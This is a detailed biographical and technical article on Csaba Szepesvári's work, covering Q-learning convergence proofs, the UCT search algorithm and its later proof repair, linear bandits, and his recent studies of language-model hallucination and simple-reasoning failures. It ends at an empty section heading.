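# Csaba Szepesvári: career and work from Szeged to the University of Alberta and DeepMind

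## What did Szepesvári study in Szeged, and what problem did he take up there?

Csaba Szepesvári is a Hungarian computer scientist who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which machines learn how to act from the rewards or penalties that follow their actions. He is a professor at the University of Alberta in Canada and, according to his university biography, *Csaba Szepesvari*, leads the "Foundations" team at the AI company DeepMind. Outside his field he is best known as co-inventor of UCT, a search algorithm. The program AlphaGo used a variant of UCT when it beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. His much earlier doctoral work in Szeged, in southern Hungary, was mostly pure mathematics. He wanted to know whether the learning algorithms then in use end up with the right answer.

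### A commuter's problem

Someone who has just moved to a city can take the tram or the bus to work each morning. She doesn't know how long either takes on average, and each day she learns only the time of the one she took. This is a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the chosen option. Here, a shorter trip is a higher reward. Taking the line that looks better so far is exploitation, and taking the other to learn more about it is exploration. She can't do both on the same morning. Her regret is the extra time she spends traveling, on average, compared with always taking the better line. If the bus averages 25 minutes and the tram 30, ten mornings on the tram add up to 50 minutes of regret.

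A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions that affect later ones, as on a journey with several legs. For a traveller, the states are the stops where she might be and the actions are the things she can board. The current state and action determine the odds of where she lands next and what it costs her. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Gépi tanulás* ("Machine Learning"), a 2004 Hungarian interview, Szepesvári explained that choosing the action with the greatest immediate advantage is often a bad policy, because a decision made today can lead to a dead end or open up new possibilities later. He mentioned manufacturing, robotics, poker and language processing as areas where the model applies.

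If the commuter had a complete timetable, including possible delays and their odds, she could work out the best policy without making a trip. Reinforcement learning is for when she has no timetable and must learn from her own trips. Szepesvári began with general Markov decision problems, which are harder than bandit problems. The University of Mannheim's lecture notes, *The Mathematics of Reinforcement Learning*, start with bandits because there are many precise results about them, while many methods for general Markov decision problems still lack proofs.

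### Degrees, advisor and mentor

Szepesvári earned master's degrees in mathematics and computer science in 1993 and a doctorate in probability and statistics in 1999, all at József Attila University (now the University of Szeged), according to the University of Alberta's *Csaba Szepesvari, PhD*. He stayed at the university's Bolyai Institute of Mathematics for the doctorate and then spent about a year with its artificial intelligence research group.

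His advisor was András Krámli, who had studied in Moscow under Yakov Sinai, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andras Kramli*. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, Szepesvári (1998) thanks András Lőrincz for introducing him to autonomous robots and reinforcement learning, and Krámli for help in formulating and proving the mathematical results. The thesis shows both influences, but it is mostly mathematics, with about a hundred pages of theorems and work on only one robot.

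Szepesvári dates his doctoral thesis to September 1998, when he finished or submitted it. He received the degree in 1999, presumably because the examination took place in between.

### One operator for many problems

Part I of the thesis deals with the commuter who has the timetable, but even then goals differ. Most people want the lowest average travel time, but someone on the way to a job interview may prefer the route with the shortest worst-case time. In a game, an opponent also moves and tries to make the outcome worse. Szepesvári handles all these cases with one tool, the cost propagation operator, building on existing work on abstract dynamic programming.

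The operator takes a guess f(y) of the cost still to come from each state y, and returns the cost of first taking action a in state x. For the ordinary commuter that is

cost of a in x = Σ p(x, a, y) · [c(x, a, y) + γ f(y)], summed over all next states y,

where p is the probability of landing in y, c is the cost of that step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. For the cautious commuter, replace the average by the maximum over all next states that have any chance of occurring. For an alternating game, build the opponent's best reply into the formula. The rest of the theory can then proceed without looking inside the operator. In well-behaved cases the optimal cost of each state equals the smallest value the operator gives there when f is the optimal cost itself (this is the Bellman optimality equation), and a policy that always picks the minimising action, a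 "greedy" policy, is optimal.

Much of Part I is about which cases are well behaved. Szepesvári defines the cost of policies that depend on the whole history using only the operator, which he says had not been done before, and gives conditions under which remembering the past brings no advantage. He also shows that policy improvement can fail. This classic method starts from some policy and repeatedly switches to whatever actions have a lower cost under the current estimates. In his example, which has one state and two actions, the method gets stuck at a cost of 2, although always using the other action would cost ½, because the better action looks worse when judged by the current estimate of 2. This cannot happen in the commuter's ordinary discounted problem, but the example shows that it can happen in the more general problems the theory covers.

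### What it means for learning to converge

In Part II the timetable is gone. Szepesvári has to give up some generality here and assume that costs add up over time, because otherwise the learning problem becomes intractable. The central algorithm is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had described in his own thesis in 1989. It keeps a table with one number Q(x, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the total cost of taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner takes action a in state x, pays the cost cₜ and arrives in y, it changes that one entry:

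Qₜ₊₁(x, a) = (1 − α) · Qₜ(x, a) + α · [cₜ + γ · min Qₜ(y, b)],

with the minimum taken over the actions b available in y. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. Suppose the commuter's entry for "take the tram from home" stands at 20 minutes. Today the ride takes 15, and her best estimate from the stop where she gets off is 10. With γ = 0.9 the new evidence amounts to 15 + 9 = 24, and with α = ¼ her entry moves from 20 to 21.

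Convergence means that, with probability one, every entry of the table tends to its true optimal value, whatever the starting guesses were. The conditions are that every action occurs infinitely often in every state, and that the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Setting α to 1/n on the nth trial of an action satisfies the condition on the rates.

The bracket in the update contains the table's own unfinished estimates, so errors spread from one entry to another, and the entries change at different times. The law of large numbers alone can't prove convergence here, although it could if the bracket were an unbiased sample of the true cost. Szepesvári's main theorem reduces the problem to the simpler question of whether the averaging would work if the correct values replaced the unfinished estimates. If it would, and discounting shrinks errors as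 they spread, the real process converges too.

The proof works by repeatedly tightening a bound on the errors. When no entry is off by more than C, the updates push every error towards γC or less, so after a while all of them lie below (1 + γ)/2 times C, and the argument starts again from this smaller bound. Random noise could push the errors back over the bound, so he proves a "rescaling lemma", which lets him study a version of the process that is scaled back down whenever it grows too large.

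Others had proved that Q-learning converges before Szepesvári did. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) lists proofs by Watkins, by Watkins and Peter Dayan in 1992, and by John Tsitsiklis in 1994, and cites Szepesvári and Michael Littman's 1996 work for generalized decision processes. Szepesvári credits Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh with some of the ideas in his proof. His theorem applies beyond Q-learning to learning in two-player games, learning for the worst case, and methods that first estimate a model of the environment and then plan with it.

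Littman, then finishing a doctorate at Brown University, had proposed the version of Q-learning for games. Several of the thesis's results first appeared in papers he wrote with Szepesvári, including one at the 1996 International Conference on Machine Learning. They met in person only after most of their joint material was ready.

### Exploring forever, but less and less

A commuter who picks her route at random every morning satisfies the conditions above, and her table becomes perfect, but she never uses it. If she always takes the route that currently looks best, she may never discover a better one. Szepesvári addressed this conflict in the last part of his thesis and in *Convergence of On-Policy RL Algorithms*, a joint paper with Singh, Jaakkola and Littman. The solution is to keep exploring forever, but at a falling rate. For instance, on the kth visit to a state, the learner can take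 the best-looking action with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise try another at random. The chances of exploring add up to infinity, so the learner never stops trying any action, but by the hundredth visit it explores only one time in a hundred. Under such a rule, both the table and the behaviour become optimal in the long run. Szepesvári lists as new the conditions under which the behaviour converges.

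A learner that converges in the long run can still waste an enormous amount of time first, and regret measures that waste. The thesis mentions regret only briefly, as the "loss caused by adaption", and cites other people's results on long-run average cost.

### The slowest agent

He did ask how fast the table itself converges. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvári (1997) showed that when the discount factor γ is above ½ and R(1 − γ) is below ½, the error after t steps shrinks at worst in proportion to 1/t^(R(1 − γ)). R is the frequency of the least common state-action pair divided by that of the most common.

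In the 2004 interview Szepesvári explained the idea without formulas. He described the algorithm as a group of agents who communicate with delays. The proof finds the agent who holds up the others and divides time into stretches of random length, each long enough for this agent to learn a little. It ignores the extra progress the others make in the meantime. The last step is to work out the average length of a stretch. In the Q-learning proof, a stretch ends once every entry of the table has changed at least once, so its length depends on the entry that changes least often.

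The whole can be no faster than its slowest part, a lesson he conceded was trivial. The precise result is that the whole is also no slower than that part, which was less obvious at the time.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.9 and one action half as frequent as the most common one, the exponent is 0.05, and halving the error bound takes about a million times as many steps. This slow rate is partly due to the choice of learning rate, since the thesis proves the result for rates of the 1/n kind. The bound is also loose. Szepesvári wrote in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* that a more complicated definition of R would probably make it tight. The calculation still indicated how slow convergence could be, which a proof of convergence alone does not. Other researchers later derived more precise rates.

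### A ball, a stick and a robot

The experiment came out of Szepesvári's work with Lőrincz and a Szeged colleague, Zsolt Kalmár. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with a gripper, eight infrared sensors with a range of about 5 centimetres, and a camera that records a single line of 64 pixels. The robot had to find a ball in an arena, carry it to a stick in one corner, and hit the stick with the ball so that the ball jumped out of the gripper. The researchers gave the robot ready-made modules such as "search" and "grasp", and counted how many it went through before reaching the goal.

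They compared model-free and model-based learning. A model-free method such as Q-learning updates its table directly from experience. A model-based method first uses the same experience to estimate the odds and costs, then plans with those estimates. It needs more memory and computation but learns more from each trial. On the robot, the model-based methods did significantly better. The best learnt policy differed from one the researchers had written by hand, but Szepesvári reports that the two performed indistinguishably.

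Kalmár, Szepesvári and Lörincz (1998), in *Module-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added that the learnt strategy seemed to exploit features of the environment that nobody had foreseen. They took this as support for adaptive methods in complex surroundings. The support is fairly thin, since they used one robot with one task, and the hard parts of seeing and grasping were already programmed. The robot learnt only when to switch between modules. In a later account, *Modular reinforcement learning*, Kalmár, Szepesvári and Lőrincz (2000) still described a learnt controller beating the handcrafted one as a future prospect.

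## What did he do in Hungary after the doctorate, and how did UCT come about?

Szepesvári next became vice president for research at Mindmaker, a speech-technology company in Budapest. He then moved to SZTAKI, the computer science and control institute of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. There he and Levente Kocsis devised UCT, which they presented in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) at a machine learning conference in Berlin.

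Szepesvári described the years before UCT in the interview *Gépi tanulás*. He must have given it in 2004, because he says he has worked at SZTAKI half-time since May 2003 and full-time only since January. It probably appeared in *Mesterséges intelligencia és határterületei* ("Artificial Intelligence and Its Border Areas"), a book of interviews with researchers that Akadémiai Kiadó published in 2008, with a foreword by Gábor Tatai.

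### A synthetic voice

Mindmaker worked mainly on speech, with some language processing and computer vision. Its team built speech recognisers for English, German and Hungarian that had large vocabularies and worked for any speaker. It also built FlexVoice, a synthesiser that read text aloud.

Most high-quality speech synthesisers of the time joined pieces of recorded speech. *FlexVoice* (2000), by Balogh, Dobler, Szepesvári and colleagues, describes a synthesiser that used a model of the voice instead. In the model, a source representing the vocal cords produces a mixture of buzz and noise. A filter representing the throat and mouth then shapes this sound. A speaker spent about five hours reading some 2,200 words and phrases that covered the transitions between English speech sounds. The software analysed these transitions in steps of 6 milliseconds and stored 20 filter values for each step.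 To read a new sentence, it lined up the stored transitions and smoothed the joins. Because the voice was stored as numbers, changing a few of them could turn a woman's voice into a man's or a child's. Each recorded voice took 2 megabytes of memory, and synthesis used about 15 percent of a 450 MHz Pentium III processor.

Szepesvári recalled that he could try machine learning on many kinds of subtasks at Mindmaker. It didn't always help in FlexVoice. The team tried a neural network as a model of the vocal-cord sound but found the results unconvincing. They also found no automatic method that marked the boundaries between sounds accurately enough, so experts marked them partly by hand. Balogh and colleagues report that FlexVoice compared well with competing products in listening tests, but they give no scores. According to Szepesvári, it won a prize for best desktop speech synthesiser at the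 annual conference of the American Voice Input Output Society and did quite well commercially.

### Controllers for unknown systems

Szepesvári was also a visiting professor at the University of Southampton, where he worked on adaptive control with Mark French and Eric Rogers. An adaptive controller steers a system, such as a bioreactor, that its designers don't fully understand. Traditionally, the designers know the system's equation except for a few numbers, which the controller adjusts as it runs. French, Szepesvári and Rogers assumed that the whole equation was unknown, so the controller has to approximate it, which can be done in many ways.

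They compared these ways by calculating upper and lower limits on the resulting controllers' performance. The result Szepesvári liked best was that a multiresolution method, which starts with a coarse picture of the function and adds finer detail, beats certain others under very broad conditions. The work led to the book *Performance of Nonlinear Approximate Adaptive Controllers* (Wiley, 2003). He called the wish for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers "the same old song", having already moved from asking whether Q-learning converges to asking how fast it does.

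### SZTAKI and the "greedy strategy"

At SZTAKI he joined a group of mathematicians who worked mostly on finance. From January 2004 he also headed a new group for machine learning and human-computer interfaces, which had two members when he gave the interview. They wanted computers to adapt more to people, for instance in conversation. Asking the user to clarify something takes time, but a misunderstanding may do more harm later, so Szepesvári treated the choice as a Markov decision process. With his doctoral student Péter Torma he also worked on following moving objects in video. Their programs kept many guesses about the object's position and dropped those that fitted the next frame badly. He said their versions were ten to a hundred times as efficient as the original algorithm.

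He was less happy with how Hungary paid for research. Most grants went to applied projects, which carry low or medium risk, and researchers often relied on the grants to top up their salaries. He said this was better than before, but called it a short-sighted "greedy strategy", a term from his own field. If Hungary wanted advanced technology of its own to apply, instead of following a few steps behind other countries, he said, the state would have to spend much more on risky basic research. The grants would also have to be large enough for researchers and doctoral students to concentrate on their work.

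Nearly everyone who had studied mathematics with him was by then working abroad, usually for purely financial reasons. A researcher's salary in Hungary was not enough to buy a home or start a family, he said, though in many other countries it was. Young researchers who stayed often took second jobs, and their science suffered. He later moved to Canada. Basic research did get some public money, though. Kocsis and Szepesvári thank the Hungarian National Science Foundation and the Academy of Sciences for supporting their work on UCT.

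### Searching by simulated games

UCT grew out of planning and games, which the two men had already worked on, and had little to do with the new group's stated purpose. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Csaba Szepesvári* page lists a 2005 paper they wrote with Mark Winands about tuning the parameters of game programs.

A Go program has the complete rules of the game, but there are far too many positions to work through, so it can simulate games instead. In the simplest kind of Monte Carlo search, the program plays many games to the end with random moves and then picks the first move with the best average result. A University of Alberta (2014) tutorial traces the approach to work by Abramson in 1990 and to Brügmann's Go program Gobble in 1993.

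Random games waste most of the effort on bad moves, and their averages can be misleading. A move that wins against nine replies but loses to a tenth has a good average, even though a competent opponent will find the tenth. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted to simulate moves selectively. They noted that if a program could rule out half the moves at every turn, a search D moves deep would take only (1/2)^D of the work, or about a millionth for 20 moves.

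UCT treats every position as a separate bandit problem, with the available moves as the options. Each simulated game starts from the current position. In familiar positions, a bandit rule chooses the moves using the average results of earlier simulations. A new position has no averages, so the rest of the game, called the playout, is essentially random. When the game ends, the program updates the count and average of every move on the path. These records form a tree that grows with each simulation and becomes deepest where the moves look good. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

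The bandit rule is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer had analysed in 2002. It picks the option with the highest score, where

score = mean + √(2 ln N / n).

The mean is the option's average reward so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. n is the number of times this option has been tried, and N is the total number of tries for all options in that position. Suppose N is 100. Option A has had 90 tries and a mean of 0.6, so its score is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92. Option B has had 10 tries and a mean of 0.5, so its score is 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46. The rule picks B next, although A has the higher mean, because ten tries give only a rough estimate of B's average reward. If B's mean stayed at exactly 0.5, the rule would pick B 44 times in a row before going back to A.

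The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If the rewards are independent and their odds never change, the chance that an option's true mean lies above its score is at most 1/N⁴. UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, and for a large class of bandit problems no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Chang and colleagues had already used upper confidence bounds to steer simulations in 2005. Their method discarded its estimates after use, but UCT keeps them and reuses them when a simulation returns to a position it has seen before. Rémi Coulom's Go program Crazy Stone, which also combined random games with a growing tree, appeared in the same year as UCT.

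### What the 2006 paper proved and measured

In a tree, the odds do change, because the value of a move depends on how well the program plays afterwards, and its play improves as it learns more about later positions. Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore allowed the rewards to drift, as long as their averages settled, and adjusted the size of the bonus. They started at the bottom of the tree, where nothing drifts, and argued that if the averages on one level settle fast enough, so do those on the level above. They concluded that after t simulations the error in the estimated value of the starting position is at most of the order of log(t)/t, and that the probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero. They left out most of the proofs for lack of space.

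They first tested UCT on artificial two-player games in which every move has a random value that the players can't see, and the sign of the total decides who wins. In one kind of game the players had two possible moves per turn for 20 turns, and in another they had eight possible moves per turn for eight turns. They used 200 random games of each kind and ran each search 200 times. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta search, the classic method in chess programs. For both, the effort grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible games. UCT could be faster when a small rate of mistakes was acceptable. Plain Monte Carlo search kept making mistakes at a significant rate however long it ran. These tests don't quite confirm the theorem, because they used a bonus whose formula changed with depth, instead of the one they had analysed.

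The second test was a sailing problem, in which a boat has to find the quickest way across a grid while the wind changes. On grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, UCT needed significantly fewer simulated steps than two other planners, ARTDP and PG-ID, to get the average error below 0.1. For scale, a single move of the boat takes between 1 and 8.6 units of time. The theorem didn't cover problems of this type. The test was also fairly easy, because the authors supplied estimates of each position's value that were accurate to within 10 percent.

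### From UCT to AlphaGo

Kocsis and Szepesvári planned to use UCT in real game programs, but Go programmers soon did so. MoGo was an early success, and Zen and Fuego followed. Go suited UCT because alpha-beta search needs a good formula for judging unfinished positions, and nobody had found one for Go. A program using UCT can instead play random games to the end and count the results.

Plain UCT starts a search with only the rules. In 2007, Sylvain Gelly and David Silver published ways to add other knowledge, and ten years later their paper won an award for lasting influence (Ukhanova, 2017, *Seminal Ideas from 2007*). Silver later became lead researcher on AlphaGo.

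AlphaGo also chose its simulated moves by adding a bonus to an average. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, give the rule as

score = Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1),

where Q is the average value of the move so far and c is a small constant. P is new. It is the weight that a neural network, trained to predict good moves, gives to the move before the search has tried it. Take options A and B again, with c = 2. If the network gives both the same weight, ½, A scores 0.71 and B 1.41, so B comes next as before. If it gives A a weight of 0.9 and B only 0.1, A scores 0.80 and B 0.68, and the search stays with A.

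A second network evaluated positions at the edge of the tree, and AlphaGo combined its estimate with the result of a playout. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the playouts and trained its network on the results of its own searches. UCT supplied the growing tree, the averages and the idea of a bonus for neglected moves, while the networks supplied the knowledge of Go needed to tell which moves deserve attention and who is ahead. In 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the UCT paper reportedly received the Test of Time Award of ECML/PKDD, the successor to the conference in Berlin.

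### The gap in the proof

The proof's step from one level of the tree to the next turned out to be faulty. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced the problem to a lemma in a longer report by Kocsis, Szepesvári and Jan Willemson. The lemma requires a kind of independence between successive results that doesn't hold in a tree. The report's argument that large departures from the expected regret are exponentially rare depends on this lemma. Such departures are more common than that even in an ordinary bandit problem, as Szepesvári himself had found with Jean-Yves Audibert and Rémi Munos in 2009. Shah and colleagues cite a personal communication from Szepesvári for the statement that the proof is incomplete, so he apparently agreed.

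They repaired the result by changing the algorithm so that the bonus is proportional to N^¼/√n, with a power of N in place of the logarithm. Leaving constants aside, this makes little difference when N is 100, but when N is a million the new bonus is six times as large as the old one. They proved that with this bonus the error after t simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, apart from a remainder due to errors in the estimates at the edge of the tree. This is slower than the rate claimed in 2006. AlphaGo Zero's bonus also contains a power of N, so its engineers had dropped the logarithm before a proof supported the change.

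The repaired proof applied to games and planning problems without chance. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends it to actions with random outcomes, which the 2006 theorem was meant to cover. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapts the argument to planners that weigh risk as well as the average result.

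### The worst case

A correct proof of convergence doesn't establish how long the search takes, and UCT can take an extremely long time. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos gave an example in which the player can stop or go on at each of 20 turns. Stopping at the first turn gives a reward of 0.95, and the reward for stopping falls by 0.05 each turn, reaching 0 at the last. Going on at every turn gives a reward of 1.

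Almost every result the program gets makes going on look like a mistake. UCT eventually returns to the neglected path because the bonus keeps growing, but the bonus depends on a logarithm, which grows very slowly. For one position on the right path to get m visits, the position before it needs at least e^(m/2D²) visits, where D is the number of turns. The same holds one step further back, so longer games lead to more deeply nested exponentials. Orseau and Munos later corrected an oversight in the proof and confirmed the conclusion.

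The repaired version of UCT does better here but is still impractical. Coquelin and Munos had already tried a bonus of the same form, and the number of simulations still grew as an exponential of an exponential. AlphaGo's rule has the same weakness if the network gives both moves equal weight. For 20 turns and a bonus constant of 4, Orseau and Munos's formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷, while trying every path in the tree would take about a million. (They print a figure larger than 2²⁵⁶, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

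The example is contrived, and a network that favoured the right path would shorten the search. Coquelin and Munos designed a version of UCT with a bonus large enough to guard against such cases, but it spends a very long time on both first moves even when one leads only to wins and the other only to losses, a difference ordinary UCT detects quickly. They therefore proposed another algorithm, which can discard bad branches early if there is a known limit on how much the results within a branch can differ.

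Some researchers doubt that a bandit rule is the right tool. UCB1 keeps losses low while it learns, which matters to a commuter, whose trips are all real. A program's simulated losses do no harm, and only the move it finally plays counts. In their position paper *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman concluded that UCT was unlikely to be the best choice for planning during play, although they acknowledged that most of the recent successes of Monte Carlo search had used it.

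## What has he worked on at the University of Alberta and DeepMind?

Szepesvári moved to Edmonton sometime between 2006, when he published UCT, and 2009, when he was teaching at the University of Alberta. His old website, *Homepage of Csaba Szepesvári*, dates from about 2011 and describes him only as "faculty", so his first rank there is unclear. It also lists him as on leave from SZTAKI and as one of ten principal investigators at AICML, a machine learning centre that the province and the university set up in 2002.

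The University of Alberta suited Szepesvári's interests well. In 2007, AICML had a lab of about 30 people working on reinforcement learning, which most AI researchers still ignored, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was one of the lab's leading figures. Szepesvári wrote on his homepage that he liked to think about how to use data most efficiently. He also counted the keywords of his publications and found that "theory" was the most common, with 80, while "application" had 31, though he warned that the numbers were noisy.

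AICML later became Amii, where he is a fellow. On a later version of his homepage, he gives his rank as professor and writes that he went on partial leave from the university in 2017 to lead the Foundations team at DeepMind. In 2020 he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post that CIFAR funds under Canada's national AI strategy.

### Learning about one route from another

In the bandit problems described so far, the commuter learns nothing about the bus from a trip by tram. That wastes information in a city with hundreds of possible routes, many of which share the same kinds of stretches. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Szepesvári studied a model in which every trial gives information about the other options. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári were then at Alberta, and Pál was at Google in New York.

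In the model, a list of d numbers, Xₜ, describes the action taken in round t. The reward is

Yₜ = ⟨Xₜ, θ\*⟩ + ηₜ,

where θ\* is a list of d unknown weights that never change and ηₜ is noise. The brackets mean that each number in Xₜ is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. For the commuter, Xₜ could hold the kilometres by tram and the kilometres by bus, and the weights would be the minutes each kilometre takes (with a minus sign, since long trips are bad). She then has only two numbers to learn, however many routes there are. The authors mention web advertising as another application.

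She can estimate the weights from her past trips by least squares, but she also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. The paper's answer is a region around the estimate θ̂ₜ that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ₜ − θ\*‖ ≤ R √(2 ln( √det(Vₜ) / (δ √det(λI)) )) + S √λ.

R is the size of the noise, S is a known limit on the length of θ\*, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the estimate stable while data is scarce. The matrix Vₜ, a record of the trips so far, starts as λ times the identity matrix I, and each trip adds to it in that trip's direction. Its determinant, det(Vₜ), measures how much information she has in total. The distance on the left also depends on Vₜ, so an error counts for more in a direction she has tried often. This makes the region an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where she has a lot of data and long where she has little.

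Suppose she has made 99 one-kilometre trips by tram and 24 by bus. With R = 1, S = 5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 8.7, so the uncertainty is 0.87 minutes per kilometre for the tram and 1.74 for the bus. If her estimates are 3 minutes for the tram and 3.5 for the bus, the tram might take as little as 2.13 minutes and the bus 1.76. The algorithm is optimistic, like UCB1, so it chooses the bus. A trip with one kilometre of each might take up to 1.95 minutes less than estimated. That difference is smaller than the sum of 0.87 and 1.74 because the ellipsoid excludes the case where both weights are at their extremes.

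### Why a smaller ellipsoid saves trips

The formula holds for all rounds at once. The commuter needs this because she consults her ellipsoid every morning, and a region that is right with 95 percent probability on any single morning will sooner or later be wrong. Her data are also not independent, since she chooses each trip based on earlier ones. Demanding more certainty every day would help, but it would make the region larger. The proof in the 2011 paper avoids this enlargement by treating the noise as a fair betting game. A gambler without an edge has at most a δ chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1/δ or more. If the true weights ever fell outside the ellipsoid, a gambler who had spread the stake over bets in all directions would have multiplied it by that much.

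The regret bound follows in a few steps. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the chosen action looks at least as good as the best action really is. The loss in a round is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the chosen action. But choosing an uncertain action also reduces the uncertainty in its direction, so large losses can't continue for long. Adding up the rounds gives a total regret, after n of them, of at most about

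d · √n · ln n,

leaving constants aside. The average loss per trip tends to zero, and the number of routes doesn't appear in the bound at all.

The size of the ellipsoid multiplies the whole regret bound and determines how long the algorithm keeps trying a bad option. The uncertainty about an option shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so an ellipsoid twice as wide requires about four times as many trials to rule the option out. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues improved the earlier bound only by a logarithmic factor, but they report a "vast improvement" in experiments. They also modified UCB1 for ordinary bandit problems so that, with high probability, its regret stops growing. The logarithmic limit mentioned earlier still holds because it concerns average regret, which includes the unlucky cases.

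Researchers still use the result, and *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) cites it fifteen years later. The result depends on the rewards being linear, and in Markov decision processes a similar assumption may not be enough. Judging by their titles in the bibliography dblp, Szepesvári's later papers include both positive and negative results. One from 2021 reports "nearly minimax optimal" learning for a class of linear models, and another from the same year reports exponential lower bounds for planning when only the optimal values are linear.

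### The Foundations team and the Edmonton office

DeepMind opened a laboratory in Edmonton in July 2017, its first outside Britain. Sutton led it with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, and the lab grew from 10 people to 27. Szepesvári started at DeepMind that year, but Hemmadi doesn't mention him in an account of the office, and it is unclear whether the Foundations team was ever part of the lab.

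DeepMind closed its Edmonton office in January 2023, during a round of layoffs at Google. Snyder (2023) reported in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind* that the company offered the staff jobs at its other sites if they would move. Amii's undated profile still describes Szepesvári as a senior staff research scientist "at DeepMind in Edmonton", which is out of date at least about the office.

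He stayed with the company. The notes to a podcast interview with Balázs Kégl, published on 16 September 2024, describe him as leading the Foundations team, and a paper dated 25 August 2025 lists Google DeepMind as his affiliation. In a tutorial from August 2026, he shares an affiliation with Martha White, an Alberta professor, and thanks CIFAR, Amii and Canada's science research council for funding. A professor on partial leave could list either affiliation, so the tutorial doesn't establish that he has left DeepMind. The podcast notes, now two years old, are the latest dated evidence that he leads the team.

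Little is on record about the team itself. The profiles describe his own research and give no list of members or projects.

### Turning to language models

The Edmonton office had not worked on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and Sutton said in 2023 that he didn't find them the most fruitful route to fundamental progress. Szepesvári began publishing on them in 2024, but they are still a sideline. Csauthors.net lists 15 different works of his from 2024 and the first seven months of 2025, and four are about language models.

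The first two papers were about when to trust a model's answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* is about letting a model decline to answer. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, which he presented with Abbasi-Yadkori, Ilja Kuzborskij and András György at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, uses repeated prompts to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge. Both continue his long-standing interest in uncertainty, which bandit algorithms also have to estimate.

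### Easy problems that models got wrong

In 2025 he helped test language models on tasks that people find tedious but not hard. The tasks in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) were counting words and letters, evaluating logical formulas, solving word problems about people exchanging apples, and planning trips between cities. A program generated the problems, so the researchers could make them longer without making any single step harder.

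OpenAI's o1 was the best of the seven models on most of these tasks. When the models had to count six different words in a paragraph of at least 150 words, with five attempts at each problem, o1 succeeded on 95 percent of the problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 40 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on none. But o1 fell below 40 percent on much longer paragraphs. On logic problems with four possible answers, its accuracy fell from 100 percent on shallow formulas to 35 percent on deep ones, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. On trips that had to include eight of 20 cities, o1 succeeded 75 percent of the time, and no other model succeeded more than 10 percent of the time.

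Much of this may come from small errors adding up. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Malek and colleagues also found models guessing, copying long names incorrectly and overlooking facts among irrelevant sentences. They used only 20 problems for most settings, so small differences between models mean little.

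Their second test was more original. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving it takes some thought. The "unpuzzle" has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon.

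| Model | Original puzzles correct | Unpuzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The models often repeated parts of the solution to the famous version. To check whether memory caused this, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these than on the unpuzzles with the familiar wording. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 33 to 52 percent.

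This is good evidence that the familiar wording misled the models. The authors go further and suggest that language models imitate their training data instead of truly reasoning, but their figures support this less well. On the 64 problems, o3 scored slightly higher on the unpuzzles (75 percent) than on the originals (73 percent). Newer models were also catching up quickly, as the improvement from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro shows. All the models in the study are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

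### The case for exact learning

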